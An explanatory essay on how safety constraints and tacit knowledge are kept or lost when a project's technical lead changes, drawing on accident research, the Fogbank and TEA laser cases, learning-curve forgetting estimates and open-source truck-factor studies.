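# How safety philosophy survives or erodes when a project's technical lead changes

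## What a technical lead carries and how it can be lost

Any engineering project that can hurt people works under limits that someone chose, such as how hot a reactor may run, how a medical device must behave when a part fails, or which abilities in an AI model call for extra safeguards. When the engineer who set these limits leaves, the limits may stay in force, lapse without anyone noticing, or be rejected by a successor. Accident investigators, organisational researchers and, more recently, people who follow AI companies have all asked what determines the outcome, mostly in different terms.

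The technical lead decides a project's technical direction and which risks it will accept. This person may be called the chief engineer, programme manager or head of research, and is sometimes the founder. A project's safety philosophy consists of the constraints it works under, the reasons for them, and the priority they get against cost and schedule.

Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, a textbook on accidents in complex systems, gives the example of a chemical reactor whose temperature must stay below a certain level. This requirement is a constraint, meaning a rule, limit or device that forbids or prevents something for safety. The designers decide to hold the temperature down with a water-cooled condenser, which creates a further constraint that water must be flowing whenever catalyst goes in. The technical lead then has to choose between a mechanical interlock and software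 to keep the valves in the right order. A lead who pays for the interlock when software would be cheaper is acting on a safety philosophy.

Design rationale is the recorded reasons for such a decision, including the rejected alternatives and the assumptions. Here it might be a note that the team distrusted software for this job and assumed a steady water supply. Tacit knowledge is what people use but have not written down, sometimes because they cannot, such as an operator's ability to tell from the plant's sound and vibration that a valve has stuck.

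Some organisations run hazardous operations through many changes of staff with very few serious failures. Researchers at Berkeley began studying them in 1984, and these organisations became known as high-reliability organisations. The standard example is the American aircraft carrier. *Safety in mind*, published by Flight Safety Australia, reports that the US Navy counted 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. Bourrier (2011) objects that people now apply the label to any organisation whose work carries some risk, whereas the Berkeley group meant organisations under a strict requirement not to fail.

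### Where a constraint can live

How well a safety constraint survives under a new technical lead depends largely on what enforces it. *Engineering a Safer World* lists physical design, processes such as maintenance, and social controls, which range from management and regulation to culture and self-interest. There is a similar list in research on organisational memory. *How do organizations remember?* (Fiedler and Welpe, 2010) uses Walsh and Ungson's scheme, in which an organisation stores its past in individuals, culture, the procedures that turn inputs into outputs, its structure and the physical workplace. For a change of technical lead, it helps to distinguish six places where a constraint can reside: one person's judgment, a team's habits, a document, the hardware or code, the organisation chart, and the law.

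A safety constraint that exists only in the technical lead's judgment is lost when the lead leaves. Suppose a reactor's chief engineer has always refused to start a batch when the water pressure looked unsteady, but nobody made that a rule. When the engineer retires, the constraint disappears without any record of the change.

Habits last longer, because the team usually stays. Operators who have always checked the water valve by hand will go on doing so for a while under any lead. A new lead changes habits mainly through what he or she praises, funds and tolerates, and much of that influence reaches the team through other people. OHS Insider summarises a study of 54 organisations, with data from 2,714 frontline workers, 1,398 supervisors and 229 senior managers, which found that chief executives affect workplace safety largely indirectly, through supervisors and workers. The comparison is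 loose, since the study concerned chief executives and workplace injuries rather than technical leads and design choices, but the finding fits the expectation that habits lag behind a change of leader.

A document keeps its wording when people leave. Fiedler and Welpe surveyed 122 people at companies with several sites, mainly in consulting, finance, cars and electrical goods, in German-speaking Europe. They found that standard procedures were linked to organisational memory entirely through codification, meaning that the company put what it knew into a store that anyone could use. The alternative, personalisation, leaves knowledge with whoever developed it and passes it on in conversation. But a document can survive without being very useful. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Leveson's book, describes the paperwork of most complex systems as voluminous, often redundant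 or inconsistent, and quick to go out of date as the system changes. When something important is missing, it is particularly likely to be the reasons behind decisions. A new lead with authority over the document can also rewrite it.

A change of lead disturbs hardware least, at least at first. Old railway signals had a weight that dropped the arm to "stop" if the cable broke, and the weight worked the same way under every manager. Leveson calls this a passive control, one that protects by its mere presence. An active control has to detect a hazard, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond before the harm occurs, so it can fail in more ways and depends more on whoever pays for its upkeep. Code runs unchanged until somebody edits it, but an edit costs far less than rebuilding a machine. Neither a hardware safeguard nor code necessarily comes with an explanation for the engineer who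 later wants to remove it.

In the organisation chart, a constraint takes the form of a review board that must sign off, a safety group with its own budget, or a post whose holder may stop the work. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that this authority lets the sailor move the operation only to a safe state, never to a riskier one. Structure also seems to soften the effect of people leaving. In the simulations in *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* (Carley, 1992), teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, but high turnover affected hierarchies less. A new lead can often redraw the chart, or can leave it unchanged and disable a safeguard by moving its money or staff elsewhere.

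Because the law is made outside the project, a new lead cannot repeal it. But standards can take years to write or revise, so they may lag behind current technology. Legal requirements are also general. A regulation may require a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, but let the designers decide how to do it. A successor who sees the analysis as a formality may be able to meet the same requirement with much less thorough work.

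Many constraints exist in several of these places at once, and the versions can diverge. Operators may abandon a habit that the manual still prescribes, or software may keep enforcing a limit whose justification nobody can find.

### Three kinds of loss

A successor may let a constraint lapse because they do not know the reason for it, know the reason but rank it below other priorities, or agree with the constraint but lack the authority or budget to uphold it.

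According to *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, accidents frequently happen because a safe design becomes unsafe when a change to the system or its surroundings violates the assumptions behind the original hazard analysis. If engineers cannot find those assumptions, they have to redo old work to learn whether a change is safe. This is usually enormously expensive, if it is possible at all, and a team short of time might understandably skip it. Even when someone in the organisation has the knowledge, it may not reach the person deciding. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, some people at NASA had long known that a second O-ring seal provided no real backup, but those who made the launch decision did not.

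It is harder to call it a failure when a new lead ranks safety differently against other goals, because someone has to rank them. Leveson and colleagues argue that in most organisations safety is a constraint on the mission, not the mission itself. A chemical plant exists to make chemicals, and the surest way to protect its neighbours would be never to build it. The lead must therefore decide how much risk is acceptable, and two competent people with the same information can decide differently. Outsiders may miss the change because the written documents can stay the same. Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA's shuttle employees received screensavers that counted down the seconds to a space station deadline, while managers went on saying that safety came first. A record of smooth operation makes it easier to give safety a lower priority, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Leveson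 and colleagues insist that reliability and safety are separate properties, because a plant can reliably make its product while poisoning the people around it.

A successor may agree with a safety constraint but be unable to act on it. *Engineering a Safer World* makes the manager of a hazard-analysis group responsible for ensuring that the group has resources, skills and authority, and a new manager may find any of these gone. The means to act may also be missing because nobody ever provided them. Todd La Porte, a political scientist in the original Berkeley group, spent part of 1997 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was taking on the production of plutonium "pits", a component of nuclear weapons. He and his hosts expected the care of such materials to last for generations. In *Institutional Strain and Precarious Values in Meeting Future Nuclear Challenges* (1998), he reported that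 some managers had begun to see steadfastness as a goal, but the production side had no resources or activities for passing knowledge from one generation of staff to the next, and sponsors had never asked for them. La Porte drew on interviews with more than 110 people, but he described his ratings as subjective and wanted readers to treat them as hypotheses.

The remedy depends on which kind of loss has occurred. A better archive helps a successor who does not know the reasons for a safety measure, but it does little for one who knows them and disagrees, and less for one who no longer has the budget. All three cases may leave the same evidence. For example, an interlock may have been removed, with the minutes recording only that the change saved two weeks.

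### Reversal, erosion and constancy

When a successor drops or changes a constraint, the reversal is informed if they know why the constraint was there and uninformed if they don't, whatever the result. An engineer who removes the water interlock because the plant has switched to a process that gives off almost no heat makes an informed reversal, and the plant may be better off with one less part to maintain. A colleague who removes the same interlock to stop nuisance shutdowns, without asking what it was for, makes an uninformed reversal, even if the new process happens to make the removal harmless.

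Safety erodes when the hazard remains and the protection against it weakens. A reversal therefore doesn't erode safety if the hazard has gone or the successor has replaced the old protection with one as good. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* treats company knowledge in a similar way. It sorts forgetting by whether it is accidental or intentional and by whether the knowledge is new or entrenched. Accidental forgetting is called memory decay when the knowledge was entrenched and failure to capture when it was new. Intentional forgetting is either unlearning, which removes entrenched knowledge, or avoiding bad habits before they settle. Companies that forget by accident mostly lose something valuable, while intentional forgetting can rid them of harmful knowledge.

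The parallel is limited, because an informed reversal can still be a mistake. A lead can understand exactly why a limit exists and still misjudge its importance relative to the schedule, and colleagues can't always tell at the time. Leveson and colleagues make this point about operators, who have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring procedures but have also frequently caused them that way. The information needed to tell a good decision from a bad one usually arrives only afterward.

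Some constraints are lost through drift. They loosen in steps that each look small at the time, and no single decision amounts to a reversal.

La Porte calls the successful case institutional constancy, a term he developed with Keller in a 1996 article. He defines it as "faithful adherence to a mission and its operational imperatives" while social and institutional conditions change. This means that an organisation keeps its commitments across generations of leaders and staff. The definition expressly allows the organisation to adapt its technology and structure where the mission requires it, provided it stays true to the spirit of the original commitment.

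That allowance separates constancy from inertia. A plant shows constancy when it replaces a worn mechanical interlock with a better design, and inertia when it still tests the old interlock every month, years after new pipework bypassed it. Inertia can protect people for a long time, which is one reason to be careful about praising an organisation for never changing. Leveson and colleagues wrote in 2009 that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years because of an inability to introduce new technology safely. The stability improved accident rates but left the system close to gridlock.

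### The limits of the evidence

Inquiries after disasters take testimony and read memos to reconstruct who knew what, so their reports can show how a change of chief engineer led to harm. Hardly anyone writes a report when a handover goes well, so accident files can't show how often such changes cause harm. Research on high-reliability organisations has the opposite bias because it starts from good safety records. Leveson and colleagues object that this does not establish that the practices observed produced those records. The organisations studied also had conditions that few projects share. According to Leveson and colleagues, their technology was stable and well understood, and the researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay or cancel flying in bad weather without major consequences.

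It is also hard to tell whether a lead's departure caused the safety philosophy to erode or resulted from it. A departing lead may take the philosophy along, but may also be leaving because it has already lost influence, for example when the budget went to someone else or people stopped answering the lead's warnings. In that case, anyone who dates the decline from the resignation will blame the successor for something that began earlier.

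A change of lead also tends to coincide with a new owner, a budget cut, a strong competitor or a new technology, any of which could loosen a constraint by itself. Improvements in safety are hard to attribute for the same reason. The Navy's aircraft losses fell from 776 a year to seven over decades in which carriers also gained angled flight decks and mirror landing systems, and the raw counts are not adjusted for how much the Navy flew. Statistical work that might separate such influences has been scarce. Fiedler and Welpe noted in 2010 that Walsh and Ungson's 1991 article on organisational memory had cited no quantitative study of the subject, and that the situation had barely improved since. Most of the evidence therefore comes from single cases, and the best are those in which documents from the time show what the successor knew when the constraint was lost.

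## Knowledge that was never written down

A departing technical lead can hand over files, drawings and a list of open problems, and spend weeks answering a successor's questions, but some of what the lead knows will still not get across. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists rely on such tacit knowledge. Acquisition Talk's *The reason bureaucratic planning doesn’t resolve weapons risk* (2021) illustrates it with an aircraft carrier's flight deck. Crews routinely get aircraft off the deck, but nobody inside or outside the Navy can list every required task in order.

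How a project can hand over unwritten knowledge depends largely on whether that knowledge could be written down at all. A reactor's chief engineer may never have noted why the temperature limit is lower than the textbook figure, although one sentence would be enough. A better handover file would preserve that reason. An operator's ability to recognize a stuck valve by its sound may be impossible to document, in which case a newcomer has to learn it by working next to somebody who already has it.

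### Building a laser from published papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had run a gas laser above about half that pressure. Physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". It was small and fairly cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could make another in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins used it in *The TEA Set* (1974) to study how a practical skill spreads, because it was easy to tell whether a laser worked.

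In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He asked each for the names of others, then checked the list by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and citations. None of these checks turned up anyone new. He interviewed members of all seven laboratories in depth and later visited the North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

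Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. One visit was often not enough, and builders who went home and failed had to visit or phone again. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never built the device.

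Much of the trouble was that the teachers did not fully understand their own lasers, so they could not tell visitors what mattered, even when they wanted to help. A member of the Canadian laboratory realised that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which builders at the time thought insignificant. He said that only previous experience had let him see it. Experts also passed on unnecessary requirements. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A group that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

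Some laboratories deliberately held things back, so these results don't show that the missing knowledge was impossible to write down. A member of the Canadian group told Collins that a published article always gives enough detail to prove the achievement but never enough for a reader to repeat it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A later article gave far more detail, including scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American university group set out to build a laser from it, but first phoned its authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. When Collins published, he did not yet know whether that laser would work. He also conceded that he had picked an unusually favourable example, since the field was too new for physicists to have learned its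 craft during their training.

The same problem has held up other experiments for much longer. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how little energy the crystal loses as it vibrates, but nobody in the West could repeat their results until 1999, about 20 years later. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) blamed at least some of the delay on the failure to transfer tacit knowledge.

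### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on knowledge that designers carry in their heads. In their view, people overlook this knowledge when they say that nobody can uninvent the bomb because the physics is in the textbooks. They drew on the historical record of how the weapons developed and spread, and on designers' recollections.

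According to a summary in The Independent, the physicists of the wartime Manhattan Project expected the difficulty to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering design tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

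MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation of designers learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. A country that wanted them back would have to reinvent part of the technology. The qualification is large because people who know that the weapons can be built, and have many of the documents, start well ahead of the original inventors.

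In a press article reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, the head of one weapons laboratory's computer-simulation programme recalled that staff under deadline pressure had left many things unrecorded and worked from drawings that nobody updated. A Los Alamos colleague said that the laboratory had to transfer "knowledge, experience and intuition" to younger staff. As part of this effort, it brought back a 67-year-old physicist, who had led the weapons-design group from 1978 to 1981, to lecture on a three-year course and write one of the textbooks. Some of the knowledge, such as what was missing from the drawings, had gone unrecorded, but the intuition may be impossible to write down.

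Designers have a stake in this question, because if only experienced designers can vouch for a warhead, the laboratories have to keep employing them. The Fogbank case depends less on anyone's opinion of their own skill.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched Trident missiles. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, most outside experts believe that it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid with gas in its pores, and that it sits between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb. The US government made it in the 1980s at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. The production facilities closed in the 1990s, and by 2000 only a pilot plant for small test quantities was left.

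That year the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed Fogbank again. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined what went wrong. Its *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that NNSA had kept few records of the manufacturing process, and that almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left.

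The NNSA saw the danger and planned to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and look into a substitute material. But the new plant started about a year late. The pilot plant lost its funding after 2003 because other warheads had priority, and although money returned in 2004, the staff did less work there than planned. The agency also shelved the substitute because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests, computer models could not yet prove that the alternative would behave identically, and the NNSA was confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. In its review of an earlier refurbishment, the agency had itself warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

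In March 2007 the agency discovered problems in the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority across the design laboratories and production plants, but this failed too. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. Of the extra $69 million, GAO reports that only $22 million went on solving the production problems, while $23 million paid for developing the substitute and $24 million kept the idle warhead-assembly plant ready. Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, however, presents the whole sum as money spent on the way to rediscovering the process.

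Los Alamos explained the technical failure in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. As The War Zone recounts, staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new plant's Fogbank was purer than the original, and this made the final product worse. The old purification process had always left behind some of an impurity that subtly altered the material's structure, and a later production step depended on the altered structure. Nobody had documented, tested or controlled this effect, and the new purification methods removed more of the impurity. Once investigators understood this, the team worked out the right concentration, added the impurity in a separate step and monitored it.

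No handover could have passed this on, because nobody knew that the impurity mattered. An engineer retiring from the original plant could have described every setting and answered every question honestly without mentioning it. The impurity stayed in the product while the plant kept working the same way, and fell too low when new staff purified the material more thoroughly. Veterans working beside the new team might still have helped by recognising the symptoms, since the new team's production failures resembled ones that the original scientists had noted.

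In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied losing either the recipe or the knowledge, and said that any new production line for such a complex material runs into difficulties. It admitted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. The agency had an obvious interest in denying that it had lost knowledge, but the impurity makes its version easier to reconcile with the auditors', because an organisation can keep a recipe and still not know why it works.

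Lost knowledge was also not the only cause of the delay. GAO points out that the new plant's late start matched the programme's one-year delay almost exactly, and argues that the NNSA might have avoided the delay by following its own plan. With the extra year, the team might have found the impurity in time. Fogbank is therefore good evidence that forgotten or unknown details can stop production, but weaker evidence that they made the agency miss its deadline.

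### What this means for safety judgment

The laser builders and the Fogbank team were trying to make something work rather than keep it safe, but a technical lead's safety judgment seems to contain similar kinds of knowledge. Some of these are much easier to hand over than others.

The past failure behind a rule is usually a plain fact that is easy to record. Suppose a reactor's engineers extended a cooling test from four hours to eight because a pump once seized in the fifth hour. One line in the test procedure would preserve the reason, and if that line is missing, it is probably because everyone was busy.

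A sense of which test results to distrust is harder to hand over. A lead can write down that a certain sensor reads low in cold weather, but experienced engineers also become suspicious for reasons that occur to them only when they see a strange result. The Canadian physicist recognised the importance of the transformer while looking at somebody else's laser. If a colleague had asked him beforehand for a list of things to check, he might well have left the transformer out.

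Deciding which anomaly matters may be harder still. Most irregularities in a working system are harmless, and a lead who stopped work for every one would get little done. Experience helps, but mostly with the kinds of faults that have already happened. A plant may also be safe because of a condition nobody has noticed, much as the original Fogbank worked because of its impurity. A new lead who modernises the plant could remove that condition while improving everything the documents mention.

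A successor shouldn't simply defer to the old lead's instincts, though. The laser experts who gave the impression that electrodes needed precise machining may have been sincere, but electrodes made from banister rail worked. Some of a lead's safety rules may be just as unnecessary, and the lead may not be able to tell which ones.

Lost safety judgment is also harder to detect than lost manufacturing skill. A laser builder knows at once when a laser fails, and the NNSA found its bad batches before it had assembled any refurbished warheads. But a team that can no longer recognise a dangerous anomaly may work for years without an accident and conclude that its judgment is still sound.

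### Is it tacit, or did nobody write it down?

A sceptic could say that most so-called tacit knowledge is ordinary information that people were too rushed, secretive or careless to record. The cases give this view considerable support. Some laser laboratories withheld details on purpose, weapons staff let their drawings go out of date, and the makers of Fogbank kept few records. Other parts of the weapons complex did much better. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium pits still in the American stockpile, and Coggeshall (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost Archive*, reports that it documented everything along the way. Hundreds of boxes of its reports, laboratory notebooks and welding procedures are now in a vault in Denver. Even the Fogbank impurity was easy to document once somebody had discovered it.

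Collins held that some knowledge may be impossible to write down even in principle, because people need unwritten rules to apply the written ones. A pupil learning algebra must already understand that *x* means the same in chalk as in ballpoint, and that it can stand for different numbers in different problems. A list of such conventions would never end and would still not settle the next case. Collins based this claim more on philosophy than on his interviews, which he offered as an illustration. Even if he is right, documents can be very useful, since readers with the same training already share most of the conventions. The computer scientist Peter Naur made a related argument about programs.

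Much of what looks like the lead's personal knowledge may belong to the team. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, explains that Collins located an important kind of tacit knowledge in society rather than in individuals, such as the craft skills that laboratories struggle to transfer without exchanging staff. On this view, a lead who leaves alone takes away less knowledge than people fear, but the loss is much greater if half the team leaves too.

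The sceptic is probably right that much of the missing knowledge could have been written down but wasn't. But some of the most important details, such as the impurity and the transformer's inductance, were ones that few people, or none, knew to be important. Telling people to write down everything significant would not have captured them.

A more promising test is to have a newcomer try the work from the documents alone while experienced people are still around to help. The laser builders did this unintentionally, and their failures showed what the papers left out. The Fogbank pilot plant could have served the same purpose in the 1990s, before almost everyone who had made the material was gone.

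## How fast groups forget when people leave

Economists have tried to measure how fast production knowledge fades when the work stops and the people who did it leave, as happened with Fogbank. They have mostly studied factories, because they can count the hours of labour that go into each ship or aircraft. Their estimates range from almost everything lost within a year to nothing lost.

### The learning curve with forgetting

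People usually get faster at a job as they repeat it. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, credits T. P. Wright with noticing in 1936 that each aircraft took less labour as a factory's total output grew. Engineers came to accept a "20 percent learning curve", in which every doubling of total output cuts the labour per aircraft by a fifth. This rule gives an aircraft built ten years ago as much weight as one built last month. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped that assumption and let old experience lose value:

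K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the group's stock of knowledge at the end of month t, and q(t) is the number of units it produces during that month. The Greek letter λ (lambda) stands for the share of last month's knowledge that survives into this month. If λ is 1, the group forgets nothing and K is the total number of units it has ever made. A second equation links knowledge to labour:

L(t) = a × K(t−1)^(−b)

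L(t) is the labour hours needed per unit, a is the hours needed when K equals 1, and b sets how steeply the hours fall as knowledge grows. For the 20 percent curve, b is about 0.32.

A factory with steady output eventually loses as much knowledge each month as it gains. Its stock of knowledge then stays at q/(1−λ), where q is monthly output and λ is the share of knowledge kept from one month to the next. That equals four months' output if λ is 0.75 and 25 months' output if λ is 0.96, however long the factory has been open. When production stops, q is zero and the stock is multiplied by λ every month.

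Argote, Beckman and Epple applied the idea to Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards mass-produced in the Second World War. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on the physicist César Hidalgo's work, quotes him as saying that they found a loss of 15% to 25% a month. At 25%, λ is 0.75, and a yard that built nothing for a year would keep 0.75¹², or about 3%, of its knowledge. On a 20 percent learning curve, its next ship would take roughly three times as many hours as the last one before the break. At 15%, the yard would keep about 14% of its knowledge and need nearly twice as many hours.

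These are extrapolations, and the formula gives implausible results when extended too far. Darr, Argote and Epple estimated in 1995 that pizza franchises kept only 47% of their knowledge from one month to the next. At that rate, a shop that closed for a year would reopen with about 0.01% of its knowledge, even though its old staff could presumably still make pizza.

### Why the estimates disagree

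Economists can't observe K directly, so they look for the value of λ that makes the formula best fit their records of output and labour hours. Anything else that raises the hours after a slow period can therefore look like forgetting.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the shipyards using original records from the US National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships a yard was building. Workers who move to an unfamiliar ship need more hours for a while, even if they remember how to build the old one. The new forgetting rates were much smaller than the earlier ones and, according to Thompson, "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts the new rates at 3% to 6% a month and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That fits the 6% rate, but at 3% the yard would still have 69% of its knowledge after a year.

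Estimates of learning have similar problems. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that as output per worker rose at Calship, one of the largest yards, capital per worker also rose greatly. Some of the apparent growth in skill may have been better equipment.

Benkard's evidence comes from the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, in a volatile market where yearly output varied from four to 42. According to data supplied by Lockheed, the labour hours per aircraft fell steeply until number 112, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had needed. The hours then rose to a second peak at number 181, finished in March 1980.

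An ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 aircraft well but cannot explain the rise. Adding forgetting reduced the unexplained variation (the sum of squared errors) from 12.9 to 2.9. Benkard's preferred version also accounts for the L-1011-500, a shorter model that entered production in 1978 and shared only about 70% of its tasks with the others. In this version λ is 0.96 a month, so Lockheed would still have 61% of its experience after a year.

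Benkard attributes the loss partly to layoffs and to a union contract that gave senior workers priority for jobs. Filling one opening could move people through as many as ten positions, and the company had to retrain them. Someone could stay at Lockheed but move away from the task where their experience was useful. A project can lose its technical lead's experience in the same way when the lead is promoted.

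Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski dispute this account. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) summarises their comparison of the L-1011 with the MD-80, an airliner from McDonnell Douglas, where two of the three had worked as economists. They added strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft to the model. They included grounded aircraft because an airline with a grounded plane may ask the factory to take parts from unfinished ones. With these additions, forgetting explained much less of the extra cost. They also found that costs rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal.

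Benkard rejected a strike in late 1977 as the explanation because output was already very low and the second peak in hours came three years later. Parts shortages are harder to rule out because Benkard had very little data on materials. Kleiner and colleagues had no records of Lockheed's shortages, so they used a substitute measure.

The strikes are also a limited test of what happens when people leave, because supervisors and managers kept working on the production line and the strikers came back. Costs might have changed differently if the managers had left for good.

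Other industries show little or no forgetting. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* covers seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm and reports virtually no loss of knowledge. Watkins, in *The Persistence of Learning and Acquisition Strategies*, re-examined data on land-based weapon systems and could not confirm that knowledge depreciates. Perhaps architects forget less because their drawings and calculations record what they know, whereas much of an aircraft assembler's skill is physical.

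| Setting | Estimate from | Knowledge kept each month | Left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 75–85% | 3–14% |
| Liberty ships | Thompson, in Hidalgo's account | 94–97% | 48–69% |
| L-1011 airliner | Benkard | 96% | 61% |
| Architectural engineering | *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* | nearly 100% | nearly all |

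### Getting rusty and leaving

A factory can lose knowledge because the people who stay get out of practice or because experienced people leave. Company totals cannot separate these causes. David and Brachet (2011) could separate them in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* because their records of ambulance runs to injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005 let them link performance to individual paramedics.

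They keep λ for the share of experience that a remaining employee retains from one period to the next. They add γ (gamma) for the share of a departed employee's experience that remains useful to the company, and μ (mu) for the value of a newcomer's recent experience compared with a veteran's. If newcomers learn as much from current work as veterans do, μ is 1, and turnover accounts for (λ−γ)/(1−γ) of the forgetting. For example, if people who stay keep 90% of their experience and the company keeps 70% of what departed employees knew, turnover causes two-thirds of the forgetting.

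That made-up example has the same proportions as their result. Both causes mattered, and turnover had twice the effect of individual skill decay. The earlier factory studies had implicitly set γ equal to λ, treating the knowledge of people who had left as equally useful as that of people still at work.

A project can try to raise γ by keeping good records or having a successor start before the predecessor leaves. David and Brachet argue that poor records make both kinds of loss worse, because existing staff cannot refresh their memories and newcomers have nothing to consult. But turnover may do less damage outside ambulance work, because an engineering manager can often give a difficult job to the person who knows most about it, while a dispatcher has to send whichever crew is near and free.

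These rates are all hard to apply to a technical lead. The formulas measure experience by the number of ships, aircraft or emergencies, and a chief engineer may have built none of the ships personally. A lead's most important knowledge may come from one near-accident fifteen years ago, and at a constant monthly rate of forgetting, almost none of that knowledge would remain.

### The truck factor

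Software researchers measure a project's dependence on a few people by its truck factor, the smallest number of developers who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before the project was in serious trouble.

The usual way to estimate a project's truck factor uses its record of changes. For each file, a program scores developers by whether they created it and how much they have changed it compared with others. It then finds the smallest group who mainly wrote at least half the files, and the size of that group is the truck factor. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) applied this method to popular projects on GitHub and found a truck factor of one in 34% of them and two in another 31%. Developers of 24 projects agreed that losing the people identified would cause trouble, while those of 27 disagreed. One developer pointed out that anyone could start contributing to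 an open-source project.

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, tested that optimism on 1,932 popular projects. Every key developer had left 315 of them (16%). The researchers counted a project as surviving if it later attracted a new key developer, and only 128 of the 315 (41%) did. Usually a single person took over, and in 64% of the survivors this happened within a year. In 52% of the survivors, the new key developers had all contributed before the old ones left.

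The researchers also wrote to the successors, and 33 replied. More than half had stepped in because they used the software themselves. The most common obstacle was lack of time, but five who had the knowledge and will to keep the project going had trouble getting permission to change the main copy of the code, in some cases because the previous maintainers were absent.

Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) found worse results in *Myth*, a much larger replication. Of the 36,464 projects they examined, including many smaller ones, about 90% had lost all their key developers at least once, and only 27% of those recovered. The difference probably comes partly from how the two teams counted departures. Avelino and colleagues treated a developer as gone only if someone else was still changing the code at least a year later, so they would not count a project as abandoned if all work stopped. Nourry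 and colleagues treated a developer as gone after a year without contributions, which would include such projects.

The two studies also differ on which projects recover. The projects that survived were younger than the others in the first study and older in the second. Nourry and colleagues suggest that an older project has had time to build a community of users who might revive it. In both studies, most recoveries depended on a single newcomer to the role, so the project often ended up as vulnerable as before.

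The truck factor can miss a technical lead. Someone who reviews every risky change and rejects the worst ones may write little code, so the program will not detect that person's departure. A project's survival also doesn't show that its standards survived. A new maintainer might revive a project by deleting the slow checks that the old one had insisted on, and the project would still count as a success.

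*Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (Rigby, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) is more directly relevant to succession. It presents case studies of Google's Chrome browser and a project at the telecommunications company Avaya, starting from the observation that developers who leave take knowledge of their decisions with them. For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies and stressed that remedies for this loss have to suit the setting.

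Audris Mockus, who worked on the Chrome and Avaya study, had earlier studied defects, which matter more for safety. In 2010 he reported that recent departures from the organisation behind a large software project were associated with a higher probability of customer-reported defects. A reorganisation can drive people away and also disrupt the work of those who remain, so the departures may not have caused all the extra defects.

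### When turnover helps

Some turnover can increase what an organisation knows. The organisation theorist James March showed this in a computer simulation published in 1991. He represented the world as a list of facts and gave each simulated employee a belief, right or wrong, about some of them. The organisation also had an official set of beliefs, which March called its code. In every round, employees adopted some of the code's beliefs, and the code moved toward the beliefs of employees who were right more often than it was.

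If employees learned quickly from the code, they soon all agreed with it, and nobody held a different belief that could correct its remaining mistakes. Replacing a moderate number of people with newcomers brought disagreement back, and the code became more accurate. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of them were right about things the organisation had wrong. With very high turnover, people left before they had learned or contributed much. When employees learned slowly, there was already enough disagreement, and turnover did more harm than good.

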